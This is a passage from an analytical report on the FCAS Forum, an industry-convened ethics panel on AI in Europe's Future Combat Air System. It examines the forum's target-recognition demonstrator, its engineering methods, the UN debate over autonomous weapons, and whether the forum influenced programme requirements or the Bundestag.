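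Spain joined France and Germany in the summer of 2022. *Working paper* (2022), by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, proposed to "outlaw" fully autonomous lethal weapons and regulate the rest. All three FCAS countries had now publicly supported the same basic rule, as had Sweden, a possible partner for Germany's next fighter.

Agreement on the ban would have settled little about the design of FCAS, because it covers only weapons entirely outside human control and nobody in the programme had publicly proposed building one. The difficult choices were in the second tier, where the papers call for "appropriate" human control but do not specify how long a pilot needs to check a target or which tasks a remote carrier may perform alone. A programme requirement would have had to specify such details, and the forum was discussing them without France.

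The French position has changed little since. In a submission to the UN, France (2024) again recommended the two-tier approach and the distinction between full and partial autonomy. In a paper for that year's meeting of the convention's members, France (2024) argued that the two-tier approach should continue to structure the talks. The most recent evidence for Germany is less specific. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Germany was one of only 35 of the 80 states represented that signed the recommendations of the A Coruña summit. These call for closer assessment of the risks of military AI and for records that make it possible to trace responsibility.

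In September 2026 the expert group in Geneva agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument, its chair later told delegates (United Nations, 2026). In November the convention's members decided to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but made no commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed starting negotiations before the November conference. Germany, France and Spain were not among them. Any member could have blocked the conference's decision, so its adoption means that none of the three did. The conference president told AFP that the next two years should clarify which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). France and Germany had proposed the same division five years earlier.

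### Why the forum remained German

France may have stayed away because it already had its own ethics committee and procedures. The committee and the remark about French procedures are both on record, but their link to France's absence is an inference. It is plausible, because a ministry that appoints its own ethics committee has little reason to send officials to a panel run by a foreign contractor. But this cannot explain Spain's limited role, because Spain had no formal process in 2021 and said it wanted to do more in the forum.

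Airbus's position in the programme is a better explanation for both countries. Airbus was the lead company for the German share, and at the launch Shephard Media's *Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE form panel on responsible tech use* described the panel as "Germany-based". Airbus could easily invite the German officials it already worked with. It had no comparable role in France, and it was in a dispute with Dassault when the forum started looking for French participants. The dispute may have discouraged invitations or acceptances, but the minutes do not link it to French participation.

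German politics probably mattered too. The programme depended on the Bundestag for money, and the Greens and the Left had called there for a binding ban on autonomous weapons. Airbus therefore had a reason to show Germans that it took the ethical objections seriously. No document gives this as the motive for choosing German members, but the suggestion to recruit from "the Berlin scene" after the election fits this explanation.

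Of these causes, the organisers recorded only the decision to wait for an in-person meeting, which delayed French and Spanish participation by about five months. The year-long gap after October 2021 probably did more damage, because it came just when Spain had offered to take a larger part.

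## Whether the forum influenced requirements or parliament

The forum had no formal authority, so it could influence FCAS only by persuading others. The table lists four grades of influence, from weakest to strongest, and the evidence needed to establish each.

| Grade of influence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Shaping public discussion | Journalists, researchers or politicians take up the forum's work |
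| Changing engineers' practice | Engineers on the programme adopt a method, test or design rule from the forum |
| Entering a programme requirement | A government or procurement document contains a demand that someone can trace to the forum |
| Entering a parliamentary decision | A Bundestag resolution or budget condition contains such a demand |

Similar wording is weak evidence that the forum influenced politicians. *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper by Azzano, Boria and other Airbus engineers, quotes the German coalition agreement of March 2018, in which the governing parties rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and wanted to ban them worldwide. The agreement came 18 months before the forum first met, so a politician who later insisted on human control may have been repeating government policy.

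The forum did reach an audience. *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, Koch and Grohs's presentation for the March 2023 meeting, lists talks at NATO research events and an online discussion at a summit on military AI in The Hague. The conveners also wrote a chapter for the academic volume *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*. This was the forum's own outreach and does not show that it changed anyone's mind. The best evidence that outsiders used the forum's work comes from a critic, Marischka (2023), whose study for the research group IMI, *Luftkampfsystem FCAS*, called the forum an important source on AI in a largely secret programme and drew on its minutes.

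### The engineers' white paper

The white paper was the forum's first attempt to turn principles into engineering. Its nine authors, who included Keisinger, picked eight uses of AI in FCAS:

- planning missions and changing the plan in flight
- detecting, recognising and identifying targets
- assembling a picture of the tactical situation
- steering swarms of aircraft
- assessing threats and aiming weapons
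- detecting cyberattacks
- training operators
- cutting the costs of production and maintenance

They considered the last three relatively harmless from an ethical point of view.

To examine such uses, the engineers chose the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary self-check with 131 questions in seven categories, written by a European Commission expert group. They tried it on only one of the eight uses, target recognition, and in two categories, transparency and accountability. They found that about 90 per cent of the questions in those two categories applied.

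One question in the slides on the white paper by Carron is whether the developers regularly ask users if they understand the system's decisions. This question can apply to a weapon, but it doesn't specify what an engineer should build, because a developer could answer yes and still not know what a pilot needs to see on the screen.

According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, when participants discussed the paper in April 2021, one objected that ALTAI applied just as well to Facebook or self-driving cars, and that nobody could derive "ethics by design" from it. The suggested alternative was to study each use in detail with the people involved, including pilots, and then give engineers clear ethical design requirements in a kind of "ethics roadmap".

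The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* gives more specific guidance by linking military uses of AI to numbered requirements. One requirement is for a view of the system's status that people can interpret. The forum has not published a comparable list.

### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

At the same April meeting, the organisers presented a first sketch of the Ethical AI Demonstrator. It deals with one task, finding the SA-22, a Russian air defence vehicle. The SA-22 carries 12 missiles on a heavy four-axle truck, which software can mistake for a construction vehicle, especially if the crew covers the launcher with a tarpaulin.

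In the scenario that Koch and Grohs later showed, a high-flying drone watches an area where the enemy is gathering these vehicles. The software searches the images, marks possible launchers and gives each a probability. A person then confirms the target, rejects it or asks for more information. This division of work was meant to let the software sort many images quickly and leave the ambiguous cases to a person.

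Marischka describes a screen with three options: "engage", "ignore" and "review". Choosing "engage" does more than confirm an identification. A pilot may be certain that a vehicle is an SA-22 and still have to hold fire because it is parked beside a hospital. Participants recognised part of this problem in October 2021, when they noted that the AI only helped to classify objects and that distinguishing military from civilian targets was harder. They made this a task for the group.

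#### Time to decide

The April sketch gave the operator 30 seconds to decide. Participants called this very unrealistic in an aircraft, where the time for a decision is usually about 3 to 5 seconds. The SA-22 needs only 4 to 6 seconds between acquiring a target and firing, so a pilot already within its range could hardly spend 30 seconds studying a picture.

The proposed answer was to design the whole network to give the operator more time. If satellites or other aircraft supply information earlier, the pilot can begin to assess a target before coming within range. Participants also expected that flying the aircraft would take less of the pilot's attention in FCAS. Designing for more time was one of the forum's most useful ideas because it turned "human control" into something engineers can measure. To become a requirement, it would have needed a minimum number of seconds and a rule for what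 happens when the pilot has less time.

#### The meaning of a percentage

The demonstrator displayed figures such as 83 or 87 per cent, and participants disagreed about what an operator should do with them. According to the FCAS Forum's October 2021 minutes, some observers consider 80 per cent high and others low.

The figure can mislead. If an area contained 10 launchers and 90 similar trucks, and the software classified 90 per cent of each correctly, it would flag 9 launchers and 9 trucks. Half of the flagged vehicles would be harmless, even though someone could truthfully call the software "90 per cent accurate".

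Marischka understood the discussion to mean that rules of engagement, the military's instructions on when to use force, could set the percentage needed for an attack. The forum did not settle this question. One participant suggested that the rules might decide the matter, but the minutes also record the view that they will never supply a clear percentage and that the person who acts must be sure and is legally responsible.

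#### Reasons for the result

One participant asked why the demonstrator did not show why it had classified a vehicle as an SA-22. A person who sees only a label and a number has little basis for disagreeing. If the screen showed that the software had relied on the number of axles, a pilot might realise that the vehicle could be a crane.

The reply was that Airbus had already developed automatic target recognition and that the mock-up would show what explanations could look like. Others put more trust in training operators to understand the software's confidence levels. When the meeting ended, participants were still asking what exactly the ethical challenge in the scenario was and what method had been used.

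The developers presented version 1.0 in October 2022 and version 2.0 in March 2023. The minutes of those meetings do not record whether the developers had changed the time limit, the percentages or the explanations.

### Explainable AI and the IEEE 7000 standard

Airbus contracted Fraunhofer FKIE and the company DMI Solutions to build a demonstrator of explainable AI, which shows users why it reached a result. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, the partners were to work with former fighter pilots, Airbus engineers and forum members, and to present first results by the end of 2021. They wanted to lay the foundations for the later certification and "ethical approval" of FCAS.

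The contract is the clearest example of the forum's discussions leading to engineering work. It also made Koch's institute a paid Airbus contractor on the forum's main project, which weakens the panel's claim to independence.

The conveners looked to IEEE 7000, a standard from an international engineers' association, for a general method. A project team that follows it asks the people affected by a system which values matter to them, then turns those values into requirements that engineers can check. This was closer to "ethics by design" than ALTAI was, because it ends in design requirements. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, introduced the forum to this approach in October 2020.

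The standard was hard to apply to a weapon. In October 2022, participants noted that it might not fully apply and considered helping to shape a related standard that would suit FCAS better. According to the FCAS Forum's March 2023 minutes, the original standard was designed for non-military uses. The minutes omit the detailed reasons for its limits and do not mention the idea of a related standard. One likely difficulty is that the people a combat aircraft affects most include enemy soldiers and civilians near a target, whom no project team can easily consult. Secrecy would also limit what the team could tell anyone it did consult.

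None of this shows that engineers across the programme changed how they worked. Airbus's marketing page *Why we need AI within Defence* describes the company's military AI as aligned with ALTAI, the list the engineers tried in 2021. If that is accurate, the list is still part of the company's approach, but the claim does not show how engineers use it or whether they learned it through the forum.

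### From discussion to programme requirements

To change a programme requirement, the forum had to produce a usable demand, get it to the people who write requirements, and persuade them to adopt it.

A usable demand has to be specific enough to test, such as "The system must not attack if the operator fails to respond" or a minimum time for checking a target. "The human must remain in control" is too vague. The forum's discussions contain material for testable rules, but its publications do not set them out. In March 2023 participants were still asking which decisions an AI may make and where FCAS needs human control. A year later, in the interview *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act* in the journal Ethics and Armed Forces, Koch called the demonstrator an "Ethical AI Requirement Definator", that is, a tool for finding requirements.

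The evidence that the forum reached the right people is much stronger. Colonel Jörg Rauber, who worked on FCAS planning at the German Defence Ministry, spoke at the first meeting about the customer's needs and requirements and kept attending. Luis Vilar, the Spanish colonel who came in October 2021, headed his country's national project office for NGWS, according to the participant lists in the FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols*. In *Statement German MoD*, Brigadier General Christian Leitges, then the German project leader, wrote that the ministry wanted to deal with ethical questions early to provide "hints to the technical development process". The forum had good access to the German side and brief access to the Spanish one, but attendance does not show that anyone passed its ideas on.

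There is no public evidence that the forum changed the requirements. A search of documents from the German Defence Ministry, its procurement agency and the three air forces found no requirement attributed to the forum. This is limited evidence because the requirements documents are not public. In July 2024 the German government told the Bundestag that the partners would develop them further as the programme went on, but it did not describe their contents.

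The air force chiefs had approved the first common operational requirements by October 2021, when the forum first saw the working scenario. Criticisms from the October meeting therefore came too late to influence that document, although earlier discussions could have done so. Later versions remained open to influence.

The conveners seem to have been unsure of their success. The timeline in Koch and Grohs's presentation ends with a new technology roadmap planned for July 2023 and the question "Implementation of the working group's insights?" Koch and Grohs also proposed extending the demonstrator to the combat cloud and placing it in an FCAS prototyping laboratory, where the German air force could give feedback. In 2024 Koch was still telling Ethics and Armed Forces that the air force had to be involved and provide scenarios.

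A government requirement may have helped bring about the forum. Ueberschär, in *Von Friedensethik, politischen Dilemmata und menschlicher Würde*, quotes the ministry's concept study for FCAS, which calls for representatives of society to accompany the technology's development from an ethical and legal point of view. She thought the forum apparently met this requirement, which concerned public involvement and not the design of the weapon.

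### The forum in the Bundestag

Members of the Bundestag had some contact with the forum. Thomas Silberhorn, a member and junior defence minister, spoke at its dinner in October 2020, and the organisers expected several members as guests in March 2023. The participant list does not name them, so nobody can compare what they heard with what they later asked or proposed.

A non-exhaustive search of Bundestag papers found only one that names the forum. In the Bundestag's *Beschaffung und Verwendung disruptiver digitaler Technologien in der Bundeswehr*, from October 2023, the CDU/CSU asked which ethical guidelines the Defence Ministry used for AI. The government listed NATO's six principles and added that human control applied to all German weapons. The CDU/CSU also asked whether the ministry planned a public dialogue to develop such guidelines. In reply, the government mentioned the forum, describing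 it as a place where people from civil society, research, industry and government discuss basic ethical questions.

The government therefore presented the forum as proof of dialogue and took its rules from NATO. It also wrote as though the discussions were continuing six months after the last known meeting.

Later papers show even less sign of the forum's influence. In 2024 the CDU/CSU submitted 104 numbered questions about FCAS, covering costs, schedules, partners, exports and missiles. None concerned the forum, ethics or autonomy. The government classified some of its answers, but those questions were about money, timing and the arming of existing aircraft, so the classified answers are unlikely to address human control. After the joint fighter project ended in 2026, Zerbin and Nolte asked about costs, usage rights and new partners, but not about limits on the drones and combat cloud, which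 they expected to continue.

The Bundestag did argue about autonomous weapons in general. In *Zur internationalen Ächtung autonomer Waffensysteme*, Al-Dailami, Nastić and colleagues, from the left-wing BSW, called the shrinking role of humans in attacks extremely worrying. In the Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the AfD asked whether insisting on human control would make German weapons less effective against drone swarms. The government saw no such danger. It cited NATO's principles and a 46-page AI concept for the Defence Ministry, and again rejected fully autonomous weapons. It did not mention the forum, though the AI concept may contain some of the forum's ideas.

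A speech about armed drones is no evidence that the forum influenced parliament. The German dispute over armed drones is older than the forum, and a remotely controlled drone need not be autonomous. According to Koch and Grohs's timeline, Koch's institute, Fraunhofer FKIE, had informally represented the Defence Ministry in these debates since 2014, five years before the forum existed.

There is also no evidence that the forum influenced a parliamentary decision. None of the known budget conditions for FCAS concerns autonomy or ethics, and the search found no other Bundestag decision that draws on the forum's work.

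### Legitimacy or restraint

Ueberschär, a theologian and member of the forum, argued that good advice depends on access to details such as the rules for using the system and its intended capabilities. The state has good reasons to keep these details secret. Without them, she warned, the panel would have little or no influence and could turn into an "Ethikwaschmaschine" (ethics washing machine), which its sponsors could point to when someone objects to the weapon.

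Ueberschär also asked what right an unelected panel has to influence a project that parliament and government must control, a question that access would not have settled. The panel's informal status gave it more freedom to choose subjects and judge independently, but its lack of a mandate would matter more as its influence grew. She thought its best opportunity was to encourage a critical public debate.

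Marischka accepted that the forum seriously wanted to build human decisions into the system, but mainly criticised it for working towards a very broad idea of human control and a narrow idea of autonomous weapons. If a pilot who approves a software proposal within a few seconds counts as being in control, and only a machine entirely beyond human command counts as autonomous, then hardly any planned weapon falls under a ban. Marischka concluded that the forum was probably doing international regulation a disservice, and also found no sign in the published material of software that would estimate civilian casualties before an attack.

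The forum's publications give this criticism some support. Marischka cites an early article in which Koch, the novelist Nora Bossong and General Ansgar Rieks, then deputy chief of the air force, called the term "autonomous weapons systems" deliberately misleading. But the criticism does not fit every member. Several of the sharpest objections to the demonstrator came from inside the forum, and its organisers published them.

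In the 2024 interview, Rieks rejected the argument that armed forces should do without AI because people cannot keep up with it. He said that AI allows a human to stay involved in a fast battle, and that an air force that gave it up would keep its sense of responsibility but lose every conflict. He wanted pilots always to be able to override the machine. Koch argued in the same interview that whoever gives up superior technology also gives up the ability to act ethically. Rieks similarly argued that a more precise picture of the situation and greater accuracy make it easier to meet ethical criteria.

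Koch's example was a frigate under attack from missiles that fly just above the water. The crew sees the missiles so late that the defences must run automatically, but the commander decides when to switch them on. Koch places responsibility on the people who use, build and design the system, and never on the machine.

This is a good answer for a ship at sea, where almost anything approaching at that speed and height is a weapon. It is less convincing for the forum's scenario, in which the target looks like a construction vehicle and may be near civilians, because the decision to switch on the system does very little to establish whether a particular attack is lawful.

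Rieks also said the aim was to reduce abuse and immoral behaviour, not to restrict what the system can do. Ueberschär had set a stricter condition, that the armed forces cannot use the technology unless someone can seriously guarantee meaningful human control in every process. The forum's minutes record no agreement on such a condition.
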